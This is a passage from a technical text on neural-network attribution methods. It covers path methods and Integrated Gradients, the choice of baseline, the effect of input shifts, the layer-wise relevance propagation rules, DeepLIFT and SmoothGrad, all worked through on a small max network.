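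Any path from the baseline to the input, not just the diagonal, defines an attribution method. The method credits each feature with the change in output that accumulates as that feature moves along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. Citing a theorem by Eric Friedman on how to share the cost of a joint project, they claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They also prove that among methods that use a single path, only the one that follows the diagonal preserves symmetry.

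*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the first claim is false as it stands. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when a participant demands more, and no participant pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for networks, whose outputs can fall as a feature increases. Friedman's theorem also covers only monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. Without his conditions, attributions along non-monotone paths also satisfy the four axioms, and can be odd.

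A detour in network A illustrates the problem. Let the path run from (0, 0) to (3, 0), then to (3, 3), (0, 3), (0, 1) and finally (3, 1). On the first leg x1 raises the output from 0 to 3. On the second and third legs the larger input remains 3, so neither feature receives any relevance. On the fourth leg x2 falls from 3 to 1 and lowers the output by 2, and on the last leg x1 raises the output from 1 back to 3. The relevance is (5, −2), which adds up to 3 as completeness requires. But x2 gets a negative score, which no average of monotone paths could give it, because raising x2 can never lower the maximum.

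Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. For smooth networks, they prove that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They extend the result to ReLU networks under a condition on the paths.

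Even the repaired theorem allows more than one method. Shapley values also qualify, because they average over monotone paths and preserve symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this using the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, the smaller input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their practical reasons for using the straight line are that it takes little computation and that Shapley values require mixtures of baseline and input that may look like nothing in the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with observing that other single paths satisfying all the axioms are easy to construct, though they are less simple. The original proof compares only fixed paths with one another,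 so it does not rule out every path that adapts to the input.

The ReLU condition matters when inputs are tied. Suppose the input to network A is (2, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). The entire line between them lies on the bend x1 = x2, where backpropagation returns different gradients for networks A and B. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (0, 2) for network A and (2, 0) for network B, which violates symmetry and implementation invariance. Shapley values, which do not use gradients, are (1, 1).

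Near the tie, Integrated Gradients is defined but jumps. The relevance is (2.01, 0) at (2.01, 2) and (0, 2.01) at (2, 2.01), although the two inputs are almost identical. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or maximum units, there may be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input, but there is a limit if the gradient's own rate of change is bounded.

### What multiplication by the input adds

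Four of the five methods use the input directly, as well as through the function. Ancona and colleagues explain why with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are the amounts that an additional dollar in each investment would add to the final capital, so one needs them to decide where to invest next. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first will contribute $105,000 and the second $10,000. These products of slope and input account for the capital that the existing investments will produce, and they rank the first investment higher even though its slope is smaller.

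The two quantities also have different units. A slope measures output per unit of the feature, so recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its slope by 100, which can change its rank among the features. The product stays the same because the feature's value becomes 100 times larger. Products are amounts of output, and only amounts of output can sensibly add up to the output.

In images, multiplying by the input also tends to produce sharper heatmaps. Some of this sharpness may come from the image itself, since the product traces its outlines whatever the network does. Ancona and colleagues consider the size of this effect unclear. The multiplication also gives every feature with the value 0 a score of 0. If 0 stands for black, the black plumage of a blackbird gets no relevance even if the network recognised the bird by it.

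### Shifted inputs

Multiplying the slope by the input removes the dependence on the unit but creates a dependence on the zero point. For example, temperatures in kelvin and in degrees Celsius differ by a constant, so the slope of a function with respect to temperature is the same on both scales, but the product of slope and temperature is not.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built an objection on this. Add a constant vector m to every input of a network, and change the bias of each unit in the first layer from b to b − w · m, where w is the list of the unit's weights. The sum inside the unit is then

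w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b,

exactly as before. All later layers receive the same values, so the shifted network gives the same output for x + m as the original gave for x. Its gradient is the same too. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation should not change in such a case, a requirement they call input invariance.

Shifting x1 by 10 in network A changes the first hidden unit to ReLU(x1 − x2 − 10), leaves the other two as they are, and changes the function from max(x1, x2) to max(x1 − 10, x2). The input (3, 1) becomes (13, 1), with the same output of 3 and the same gradient (1, 0), but gradient times input changes from (3, 0) to (13, 0), which is more than four times the output. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) also changes. Along the line from (0, 0) to (13, 1), the second input determines the output for the first five sixths of the way, so the average gradient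 is (1/6, 5/6) and the relevance is about (2.17, 0.83). These scores still add up to 3, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem.

This shift happens to leave the occlusion and Shapley attributions unchanged. But a shift of −10 turns the input into (−7, 1), and all four methods then give (−7, 0) if the baseline remains (0, 0). The feature that alone determines the output then appears to lower it.

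Implementation invariance does not apply here because the original and shifted networks compute different functions. At (3, 1), for instance, the original network returns 3 and the shifted network returns 1. The axiom does not cover two functions that differ by a change of scale or zero point, so Nielsen and colleagues list input invariance as a separate requirement.

The natural reply is that the baseline must shift with the inputs. When x1 moves by 10, the old baseline (0, 0) becomes (10, 0). The difference between input and baseline is then still (3, 1), the slopes along the line are unchanged, and Integrated Gradients again gives (3, 0). Occlusion and Shapley values again give (2, 0) and (2.5, 0.5). Gradient times input has no explicit baseline to move, so one has to rewrite it as (x − x′) ⊙ ∇f(x), which shows that the original formula has an implicit baseline of x′ = 0.

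The literature contains a general form of this reply. The axiom of affine scale invariance, which Lundstrom and colleagues take from work on cost sharing, requires that

A(x, x′, f) = A(T(x), T(x′), f ∘ T⁻¹),

where A gives the attribution, T rescales or shifts a feature, and f ∘ T⁻¹ first undoes this change and then applies f. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom, so it depends on neither the unit nor the zero point as long as input, baseline and function change together.

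Experiments by Kindermans and colleagues partly support the reply. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and compared it with a copy adjusted for values from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients produced different heatmaps for the two networks when the baseline was all zeros, but identical ones when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black had shifted from 0 to −1 with the other pixel values.

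They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image. They had defined the black baseline as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it could not include the checkerboard, and the pattern appeared in the heatmaps. In another test, they computed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation of a digit.

Affine scale invariance also covers these shifts, but only if the checkerboard becomes the new baseline. The failure therefore lies in the rule for choosing the baseline, not in the formula of Integrated Gradients. But someone who receives a finished network without a record of how its inputs were prepared cannot tell from the weights or the output function which input is supposed to represent "nothing". A cat in a heatmap is easy to spot, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation of a language or audio network might go unnoticed.

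### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero that also contains no signal, such as a black image. The second condition is necessary because tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope can reduce its "elephant" score to zero. The altered photograph would meet the first condition, but an explanation that used it as the baseline would reflect those changes as well as the input. For text, they use a vector of zeros. This vector matches no actual word, but training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

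A different baseline changes the comparison behind an explanation. If the baseline for network A is (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), the second input is larger on the first half of the line to (3, 1) and the first input is larger on the second half, so both average slopes are 1/2. The inputs change by 3 and −1, so Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5). The negative score is correct for this comparison, since x2 fell from 2 to 1 and lowered the output over the first half of the line. Sarpong and Commey describe such cases as disagreement without error. In their example, the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1), the relevance is (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only x2 differs from the second baseline.

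How much the choice of baseline matters in practice depends on the data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 photographs, using a score that is higher when the top-ranked pixels have more influence on the output. Standard Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight path with one that runs from coarse to fine image structure, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 across the three baselines. For text, however, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports that performance depended only weakly on the baseline, and that zeros were always among the best choices.

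Researchers also differ on what makes a baseline neutral. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) hold that a neutral input must lie on the network's decision boundary, where it favours no class over another. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, samples points on this boundary and selects one for each input. One aim is to make the sign of a score clear. In a brain scan, for example, a positive score for a region's volume should mean that a larger volume moves the patient towards the predicted class.

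They tested the algorithm only on synthetic data with few features, so it is uncertain how well it works for images. In an image task, a point on the boundary could easily be the kind of manipulated photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues warn against. An operator whose baseline is found this way is still function-only, because the boundary depends only on the outputs. However, it is generally no longer linear, because the baseline changes with the function.

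In the natural sciences, the baseline can be a state of the system under study. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests that an explicit baseline may be an advantage because it makes clear which question the explanation answers. The paper also cautions that an average state may never occur in nature, in which case the network has to make predictions for conditions unlike any in its training data.

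Another approach, Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this method and rejects the idea that the baseline is a harmless implementation detail. With the two baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2), network A's relevance at (3, 1) is the average of (3, 0) and (1.5, −0.5), which is (2.25, −0.25). These scores add up to 2, the output of 3 minus the average baseline output of 1. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this form of completeness in general and show that implementation invariance and linearity also carry over. The explanation no longer depends on one arbitrary baseline, but it does depend on which inputs serve as baselines. A patient's scan will generally receive different scores when compared with scans of healthy people than when compared with scans of all patients in the hospital.

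## The view that relevance should use weights and activations

Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values explain a prediction using the network's behaviour on other inputs, such as a baseline. Researchers who favour weight-dependent operators start from the forward pass on the input being explained, because it shows how the network computed its output. For example, network A computes its output at (3, 1) as 2 + 1, and this split cannot be recovered from the function max(x1, x2).

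Working layer by layer also reduces the problems of explaining a deep network in one step. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, begins with the textbook way to explain a nonlinear function, a Taylor expansion. It approximates the function near a reference point by a linear formula whose terms give one score per feature. This works badly for a deep network. Few reference points are both close to the input and similar to real data. The gradient changes so erratically between inputs that scores based on it are noisy, an effect known as shattered gradients. A prediction also combines small local patterns with the overall arrangement of the image, and a single linear formula cannot capture both. These difficulties largely disappear between adjacent layers, because each unit only applies a ReLU to a weighted sum.

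Working back through the layers is also fast, taking about as long as computing one gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients needs many. Samek and colleagues report that software can produce hundreds of these explanations per second on a graphics processor. They acknowledge that one needs access to the inside of the network and has to design the backward pass for each type of layer.

### Conservation of relevance

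The best-known procedure of this kind is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the class score f(x). Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it from the layer below, and this continues down to the input features. If R_{j←k} is the share that unit j gets from unit k, the constraints are

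Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k and R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}.

Under the first equation, a unit passes on exactly the relevance it has, and under the second, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above it. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, so the scores of the input features add up to f(x). This property is called conservation, and it is the counterpart of completeness for a method without a baseline.

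Conservation does not determine the size of each input's share. For example, the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) has value 2 at (3, 1), where its inputs contribute 3 and −1. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute contributions gives (1.5, 0.5), while dividing it in proportion to the signed contributions gives (3, −1). Both pairs add up to 2. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to argue against absolute contributions, because every feature's relevance would have the same sign as the output and no feature could count against a prediction. They propose shares proportional to the signed contributions in the forward pass.

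### The propagation rules

Let a_j be the activation of unit j, meaning its value after the ReLU, or the value of feature j in the input layer. Let w_jk be the weight from unit j to unit k, and b_k the bias of unit k. The basic rule, LRP-0, is

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j·w_jk / (Σ_i a_i·w_ik + b_k) ] · R_k.

The numerator is the contribution of unit j to unit k, and the denominator is the total input to unit k before its ReLU. This total includes the bias, which is not a feature but absorbs part of the relevance, so the relevances of the features add up to f(x) only approximately. Network A avoids this problem because it has no biases.

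At (3, 1) the output relevance is 3. The hidden units contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the output, so these are their relevances. The first hidden unit has the value 2, to which x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes −1. It therefore passes 3/2 · 2 = 3 to x1 and −1/2 · 2 = −1 to x2. The second hidden unit depends only on x2, so it passes its whole relevance of 1 to x2. In total, x1 gets 3 and x2 gets −1 + 1 = 0.

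LRP-epsilon adds a small number ε to the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j·w_jk / (ε + Σ_i a_i·w_ik + b_k) ] · R_k.

This prevents division by numbers close to zero, which would produce very large shares of opposite sign. It also removes some relevance at each unit. The proportion removed is largest where the unit's value is small, so these units contribute almost nothing to the explanation.

LRP-gamma gives positive weights more influence. With w⁺ = max(0, w), the rule is

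R_j = Σ_k [ a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) ] · R_k,

where the sum in the denominator includes the bias, treated as the weight of an extra unit with activation 1. For γ = 0 this is LRP-0. For γ = 1, positive weights count double. In network A the hidden units still get 2, 1 and 0, but the contributions to the first hidden unit become 6 and −1, so it passes 6/5 · 2 = 2.4 to x1 and −0.4 to x2.

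As γ grows, the result approaches the positive-weights rule, often written LRP-z⁺, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j·w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁺ ] · R_k.

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so in the hidden layers the positive contributions are exactly those with positive weights. The table shows each rule applied to network A at (3, 1). It uses ε = 1, which is far larger than in practice, to make the effect of ε visible.

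| Rule | Hidden relevances | ReLU(x1 − x2) to x1, x2 | ReLU(x2) to x2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, −1 | 1 | (3, 0) |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5, 0.75, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.375 | (1.5, −0.125) |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2.4, −0.4 | 1 | (2.4, 0.6) |
| Positive weights | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | (2, 1) |

The disagreement comes from the first hidden unit, through which x2 lowers the output. In LRP-0, this negative share cancels the positive share from the second unit. The positive-weights rule drops the negative share, so x2 keeps a relevance of 1 even though a small change in x2 would not affect the output.

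A related family of rules, LRP-αβ, distributes α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The positive-weights rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the other cases require every unit to have contributions of both signs. In network A at (3, 1), the output unit has only positive ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, software that omits the missing negative part passes 6 to the hidden layer instead of 3, and the final relevance is (8, 0), although the output is 3. Gibaru and Nyiri repair the rule by letting a unit with contributions of only one sign distribute all its relevance among them. The result is then (4, −1), which sums to 3.

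### Deep Taylor decomposition

With so many rules on offer, the choice among them could look arbitrary. Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory by Montavon and co-authors, derives most of them from one principle. It applies the Taylor expansion to each unit separately instead of once to the whole network. The theory assumes that the relevance of unit k has the form a_k · c_k, where c_k does not change with the activations in the layer below. While the unit is on, its relevance is then a linear function of those activations, and the expansion around a reference point ã is exact:

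R_k(a) = R_k(ã) + Σ_j (a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k.

If ã lies on the boundary where the unit switches off, R_k(ã) is zero and the terms of the sum distribute all of the relevance. Each way of choosing ã gives a propagation rule.

In network A, the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) switches off where x1 = x2, and c_k equals 1 for the rules below. The reference points for the input (3, 1) are as follows.

| Rule | Reference point | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
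|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Positive weights | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Squared weights | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

LRP-gamma, for instance, starts at (3, 1) and reduces both inputs, but it reduces the input with the positive weight twice as fast relative to its size. It meets the line x1 = x2 at (0.6, 0.6). The inputs have then fallen by 2.4 and 0.4, and multiplying these differences by the weights 1 and −1 gives the shares, 2.4 and −0.4. The last rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It uses the nearest point on the line and is meant for a first layer whose inputs can take any value.

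The theory explains why Samek and colleagues distrust LRP-0 in deep networks. LRP-0 uses the origin as its reference point, which is usually far from the actual activations, so the comparison includes much that is unrelated to the input. LRP-epsilon uses a point between the origin and the activations, and LRP-gamma also uses one closer to the activations.

This justification has limits. The assumption that c_k is constant holds only approximately for rules other than LRP-0. Samek and colleagues defend it by arguing that c_k depends on the activations only through nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. LRP-αβ has no such derivation except when α = 1 and β = 0. The theory also does not determine which reference point is right. With the squared-weights rule in the first layer, network A's relevance at (3, 1) is (1, 2), which ranks x2 above x1.

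### The composite rule

In practice, different layers get different rules, a combination called a composite rule or LRP-CMP. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-epsilon for the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-gamma or LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers below, which apply the same small filter at every position of the image. A stack of convolutional layers is strongly nonlinear, so it is hard to determine whether an individual pixel has a positive or negative effect. LRP-gamma and LRP-αβ favor positive contributions, which spreads the relevance over groups of pixels instead. The first layer can have its own rule, which accounts for the range of possible pixel values. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern for VGG-16. It uses the positive-weights rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-epsilon above them.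 In the first layer, it divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs.

For network A at (1, −2), the input relevances depend on which rule each layer uses. The hidden values are 3, 0 and 2, the third unit has an output weight of −1, and the output is 1. If both layers use the positive-weights rule, the first hidden unit receives the whole relevance of 1, because the third unit's output weight is negative. Both inputs contribute positively to the first unit, x1 with 1 and x2 with 2, so the result is (1/3, 2/3). If the output layer uses LRP-0 instead, the hidden relevances are 3, 0 and −2. The positive-weights rule then distributes the first unit's 3 as 1 to x1 and 2 to x2, and the third unit's −2 goes to x2 and cancels its 2, so the result is (1, 0).

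LRP users must also decide how to treat other parts of the network. A max-pooling unit passes all its relevance to its largest input. Users usually merge batch normalization, which rescales the values between layers, into the weights of a neighbouring layer before LRP starts. This leaves the output function unchanged, so it would not affect an operator that uses only that function. Integrated Gradients requires the choice of one baseline, whereas LRP requires a choice in every layer, though theory and practice offer guidance.

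### LRP-0 and gradient times input

One member of the LRP family is function-only after all. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input, provided that the denominators include the biases. The proof works from the output down and shows that in every layer

R_j = a_j · g_j, where g_j = ∂f/∂a_j.

For the output unit, the relevance is f and the slope of f with respect to itself is 1, so the equation holds. Suppose it holds for all units k in one layer, and let z_k = Σ_i a_i·w_ik + b_k be the value of unit k before its ReLU.

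1. If unit k is on, then a_k = z_k. Its relevance is therefore z_k · g_k, and the division by z_k in the LRP-0 formula leaves g_k. Unit k passes a_j · w_jk · g_k to unit j.
2. If unit k is off, then a_k = 0. Its relevance is zero and it passes on nothing.
3. Adding up the shares gives R_j = a_j · Σ w_jk · g_k, where the sum runs over the units that are on.
4. By the chain rule, this sum is g_j, because a ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

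So the equation also holds one layer down, and so on down to the input layer, where it is R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. The output unit has no ReLU, so the division there also requires f(x) ≠ 0. Gibaru and Nyiri extend the result to networks with max-pooling.

Leaving the biases out of the denominators breaks the equivalence. Consider the function x1 + x2 + 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

ReLU(x1 + 1) − ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2),

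or with the constant attached to x2 instead. At (1, 1) the output is 3. With biases in the denominators, both networks give (1, 1), and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. Without them, the first network gives (2, 1) and the second (1, 2), because the bias's share goes to whichever input happens to enter the same unit. The scores now add up to the output, but they depend on the weights.

Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result that covers other nonlinear functions. If φ is the function that a unit applies to its sum z, backpropagation multiplies by the slope φ′(z). They show that LRP-epsilon is equivalent to replacing this slope with the ratio φ(z)/z and multiplying the resulting gradient by the input. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the slope. For tanh at z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so a unit near its maximum influences LRP much more than it influences the gradient.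 This ratio ignores ε. Including ε gives φ(z)/(z + ε), which makes LRP-epsilon weight-dependent even for ReLU units. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the function, but it makes ε smaller relative to z.

Gibaru and Nyiri show that the positive-weights rule also has the form of an input multiplied by a modified backward pass. In this pass, the slope of an active unit becomes its sum divided by the total of its positive contributions. For the first hidden unit of network A at (3, 1), this ratio is 2/3, so x1 gets 2 instead of the 3 it gets under LRP-0.

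### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and co-authors, combines backward propagation with a baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. In its main version, the Rescale rule, the slope of each unit becomes

(φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′),

where z′ is the unit's sum for the baseline. This is the average slope between the two values. The final step multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, and the scores add up to the difference in output.

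The one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the benefit at x = 2, where gradient times input, and therefore LRP-0, gives no relevance. As x goes from the baseline 0 to 2, the ReLU's sum goes from 1 to −1 and its value from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 1/2. DeepLIFT gives the feature 1/2 · 2 = 1, the same as Integrated Gradients, with a single backward pass. The two methods also agree on network A at (3, 1), for both the baseline (0, 0) and the baseline (0, 2). They can differ in deeper networks, where DeepLIFT averages slopes unit by unit and Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole function.

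### Noise, faithfulness and class on VGG-16

LRP-0 equals gradient times input on VGG-16, so comparing it with the other rules on that network tests the claim that gradients are too noisy. Gibaru and Nyiri added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The output barely changed, but 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU units switched on or off, and 2,785 max-pooling units selected a different input as the largest. The typical LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, about 25 times as much as the typical map from the positive-weights rule.

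They also blurred square patches of 200 photographs, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant. A larger gap between the two class-score curves means that the map better identifies what the network relies on. For a random map, the gap is about zero.

| | LRP-0 | Positive weights | LRP-αβ (2, 1), repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of the map under noise | 1.5% | 0.06% | 0.073% |
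| Output left to the biases | 92% | 16% | 32% |
| Negative relevance in the map | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Blurring score | 0.053 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between two classes | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results for noise and blurring clearly favour the weight-dependent rules, but the last row is less favourable to them. It compares the pixel rankings for the predicted class and the runner-up, ignoring signs. Under the weight-dependent rules the two rankings are almost identical, because the class enters the calculation only at the output layer. Such a map may locate the animal well without showing why the network preferred one breed to another.

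In network A, the stability comes from the positive-weights rule. Near the tie at (2, 2), LRP-0 jumps just as Integrated Gradients does. The positive-weights rule does not jump, giving (0.01, 2) at (2.01, 2) and (0, 2.01) at (2, 2.01). However, at (2.01, 2) it attributes almost all of the output to x2, although x1 is the larger input. In network B, which computes the same function, x1 gets all the credit at that point. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that, under mild conditions, the positive-weights rule is continuous where a single ReLU unit switches, whereas LRP-0 can jump. Every rule can jump when a different input to a max-pooling unit becomes the largest.

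The equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient times input does not hold for newer architectures. ConvNeXt-Tiny, another image classifier, uses GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. On this network, the two methods' maps had a rank correlation of only 0.12, and LRP-0 had the better blurring score, 0.216 against 0.063.

### Relevance as a measure over paths

LRP is a procedure, and conservation alone does not explain what quantity it computes. Xiong and colleagues define this quantity using measure theory. They consider paths that run from an input feature to an output with one unit per layer, and define relevance as a function R on sets of these paths. The empty set has relevance 0, the set of all paths has relevance 1, and the relevance of non-overlapping sets adds up. A probability also has these properties, but relevance can be negative, so R is a normalized signed measure. The relevance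 of a unit is the total relevance of all paths through it.

To assign values to the paths, Xiong and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that relevance has the Markov property, so that the share a unit passes to another does not depend on the path by which the relevance arrived. The relevance of a path is then a product,

R(n_0, …, n_L) = R(n_0 | n_1) · R(n_1 | n_2) · … · R(n_{L−1} | n_L) · R(n_L),

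where n_0 is the input feature, n_L the output, and R(n_0 | n_1) the fraction of n_1's relevance that goes to n_0. The fractions come from an LRP rule. The other assumption is that the contributions to each unit have a positive sum, so that dividing by it yields fractions that add up to 1. Taken literally, this fails for the third unit of network A at (3, 1), whose only contribution is −1. The failure is harmless because that unit has no relevance to pass on.

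Three paths in network A matter at (3, 1). Multiplying the entries by the output of 3 gives back the LRP shares.

| Path | LRP-0 | LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | Positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → ReLU(x1 − x2) → output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| x2 → ReLU(x1 − x2) → output | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0 |
| x2 → ReLU(x2) → output | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Xiong and colleagues prove that an LRP backward pass computes exactly such sums over paths, for any chosen set of units. The proof rearranges the sum of products so that it can be computed layer by layer, as in calculations with probabilities. This takes far less work than adding up the paths one by one. A small network they use for handwritten digits, with layers of 784, 256, 128 and 10 units, has about 257 million paths but only some 235,000 connections.

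A further theorem relates the measure to an older definition of path relevance, which multiplies the shares first and rescales the total afterwards. The two definitions agree if all units in a layer pass on the same fraction of their relevance. LRP-epsilon does not meet this condition: in network A with ε = 1, the first hidden unit passes on 2/3 of its relevance and the second 1/2. The new definition avoids the problem by normalizing each unit's shares separately. But this division cancels the factor that contains ε, so the result is LRP-0, which lacks the damping that is the reason to choose LRP-epsilon.

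The measure can score combinations of units in different layers. In the digit network, Xiong and colleagues removed units from two layers, separately and together, to measure their joint effect on the output. The units' joint relevance correlated at 0.95 with this effect, compared with 0.46 for the sum of their individual LRP scores. That sum is a weak baseline because it cannot represent an interaction. With three layers, the correlation for joint relevance fell to 0.45.

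The theory specifies what LRP computes once someone has chosen a propagation rule, but it doesn't determine which rule to choose. All three columns of the table are normalized signed measures with the Markov property, yet they give different relevance values for x2.

### Relevance as optimal transport

Gibaru and Nyiri present LRP as the solution of an optimal transport problem. Optimal transport studies the best way to move a quantity from one place to another. Here the quantity is relevance, which moves from the output to the inputs along the network's connections. A flow assigns an amount π_jk to each connection that carried a nonzero contribution in the forward pass. The flow is admissible if the amounts at the output add up to f(x) and every hidden unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives.

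Many flows are admissible, so the problem also needs a reference: a number ρ_jk for each connection, taken from the forward pass. The solution is the admissible flow whose proportions at each unit are closest to those of the reference. The distance is a relative entropy,

H = Σ_k n_k · Σ_j p_jk · log(p_jk / q_jk).

Here n_k is the sum of the absolute amounts at unit k, p_jk is connection j's fraction of that sum, and q_jk is the corresponding fraction for the reference. H is infinite unless, at each unit, the signs of the flow all match those of the reference or are all opposite to them.

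The main theorem assumes that the reference amounts at the output and at each active hidden unit do not add up to zero. It then states that exactly one admissible flow minimizes H, that the minimum is 0, and that this flow divides the relevance R_k of each unit in proportion to the reference:

π_jk = (ρ_jk / Σ_i ρ_ik) · R_k.

This follows because relative entropy is zero only when the two sets of fractions are equal, and one can always build an admissible flow with the reference fractions by starting from the output. The condition on signs makes that flow unique. In the example from Bach and colleagues' argument, the shares (3, −1) and (1.5, 0.5) have the same sum and the same absolute fractions, 3/4 and 1/4, but only the first pair has the same signs as the contributions.

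The solution is LRP-0 if the reference consists of the signed contributions a_j·w_jk, and the positive-weights rule if it consists of their positive parts. LRP-αβ corresponds to a third reference, and the constraint that hidden units conserve relevance excludes the faulty version that turned 3 into 8. LRP-epsilon is not a solution for any reference, because it loses relevance at the hidden units.

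The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests, because any conservative rule that divides relevance in fixed proportions is optimal for a reference with those proportions. The minimum is zero, which means that conservation never conflicts with the reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem does not single out a reference or guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

A variant does involve a trade-off. It compares the amounts of relevance on the connections with the reference, instead of the proportions at each unit, and computes the solution with Sinkhorn's iterative method. For example, suppose an input of 1 feeds two hidden units with weights of 1, and their output weights are 4 and 1, so the output is 5. LRP splits this using the last layer alone and sends 4 through the first unit, while the variant balances both layers and sends 10/3.

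Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the function unchanged. LRP still sends 4, but the new rule sends 30/7. The new rule is therefore sensitive to a change of scale that does not affect the positive-weights rule. It also did worse than the positive-weights rule on VGG-16, with a blurring score of 0.329 against 0.431, and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16.

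The same framework can trace which hidden units carry the relevance of a chosen part of the image, which the output function alone cannot show. Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using VGG-16 and the positive-weights rule. The head typically got 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. In the last convolutional layer, half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter. The ten most important channels for the head and the ten for the body typically had three in common. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that these figures describe the flow of relevance under one rule and do not measure the channels' causal effects.

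## Methods that fit the definition only in part or not at all

Definition 2.1 provides only for scores of input features, so it doesn't cover scores for hidden channels. Bykov and colleagues nevertheless stress that their framework works with any existing explanation method. This claim does not go far beyond the definition, which excludes only methods that need something besides f, x and W or that return something other than one score per feature. A method that needs an extra input, such as a baseline, still fits if the user can fix that input in advance.

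### Random noise and random samples

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and co-authors introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017), is a remedy for noisy gradients. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

R(x) = (1/n) · Σ_i ∇f(x + ε_i).

Each ε_i is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For network A at (3, 1) with σ = 1, a noisy copy has the gradient (1, 0) if its first coordinate is still the larger one, which happens with a probability of 92%, and (0, 1) otherwise. With ten copies, about 44% of runs return (1, 0) and about 38% return (0.9, 0.1). A single run is therefore not a function of x and W, but the expected value is:

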